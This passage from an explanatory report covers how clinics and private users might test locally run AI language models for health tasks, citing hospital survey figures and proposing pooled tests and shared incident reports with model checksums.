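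Careful checking also takes time. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health describes a 2026 study at Dartmouth of local and hosted models, in which editing AI drafts could take doctors longer than writing the replies themselves. The clinic should time a few weeks of work with and without the model. If the summaries save time only when nobody checks them properly, the doctors should stop using them.

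### How many organizations test AI locally

The best figures come from US hospitals and cover predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of readmission. Among hospitals using such software in 2024, 71 percent had checked all or most of it for accuracy, 57 percent had checked all or most of it for bias, and 58 percent had continued to monitor all or most of it after installation (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*).

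In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analyzed the same survey with a slightly broader group of hospitals. They found that 46.7 percent did all three checks for most of their predictive models and 32.6 percent did none. The hospitals reported their own practices, and about half of those invited didn't respond.

The use of language models has since grown much faster than that evidence. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025. In 2025, 42 percent used it to write messages to patients and 32 percent had a chatbot for patients. No comparable published figures show how many of these hospitals tested the generative tools on their own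 data.

There also seem to be no figures for small practices. If a third of hospitals using predictive AI skip all three checks for most of their models, practices without an IT department very probably test theirs less. The four doctors would be unusual if they completed even the 60-letter version.

### What a private user can do

The person with the laptop can't run a meaningful test. Even 20 good answers in a row would leave room for an error rate of about 15 percent, and the user may not recognize a bad answer. A few precautions are still worth taking:

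- Use a current model from a known developer, in the largest size that runs well, and start a new chat for each health question so that old text doesn't fill the context window.
- Keep to questions whose answers are easy to check, and take anything about medication or urgency to a pharmacist, a doctor or a health phone line.
- Keep the numbers for emergency services, a poison center and a crisis line somewhere other than the chat.

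Xie, Liu and Liu, in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, similarly class general education and preparing for a visit as low-risk, and medication advice and interpreting a diagnosis as higher-risk. They also point out that a single session can move from low-risk to higher-risk uses. The user's best defense is to notice when the answer to a question could change what they take or whether they seek help.

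### Pooled tests and shared incident reports

Thirty clinics that use the same model file, runtime, settings and prompt could test 100 letters each. Each clinic would spend about three hours and 20 minutes scoring its letters, and together they would have 3,000 cases, enough for the 0.1 percent bound.

A pooled error rate can hide a high rate at one clinic, though. If one of the 30 clinics receives mostly blurred faxes and has a 3 percent error rate while the others have no errors, the pooled rate is only 0.1 percent. Each clinic would therefore also need to check its own results.

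Clinics could also share test cases, which would be especially useful for crises that a small practice seldom sees. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) offers more than 2,000 public messages sorted into types of mental health crisis, with a scoring guide designed by experts. Developers may train on public cases, so a shared collection should keep some cases private.

Incident reports can uncover faults that are too rare for any realistic test to catch. Suppose a model gets a particular drug wrong once in 10,000 answers. A clinic that asks for 40 answers a day would see the fault about once a year and would probably take it for a fluke. Across 1,000 such clinics, the fault would appear about four times every working day.

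A useful report would include the model file's checksum, the runtime version, the settings, the prompt with patient details removed, and what went wrong. Other clinics could use the checksum to see whether they have the same file, even under a different name. Xie and colleagues suggest tracking how often the model, platform, time and data source are available when someone reviews a complaint about AI advice. A private user could save the same details with the chat.

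Error reports alone can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many answers were fine or how many errors went unreported. No reporting scheme designed for local models seems to exist yet, and someone would have to pay people to read the reports and warn other clinics.
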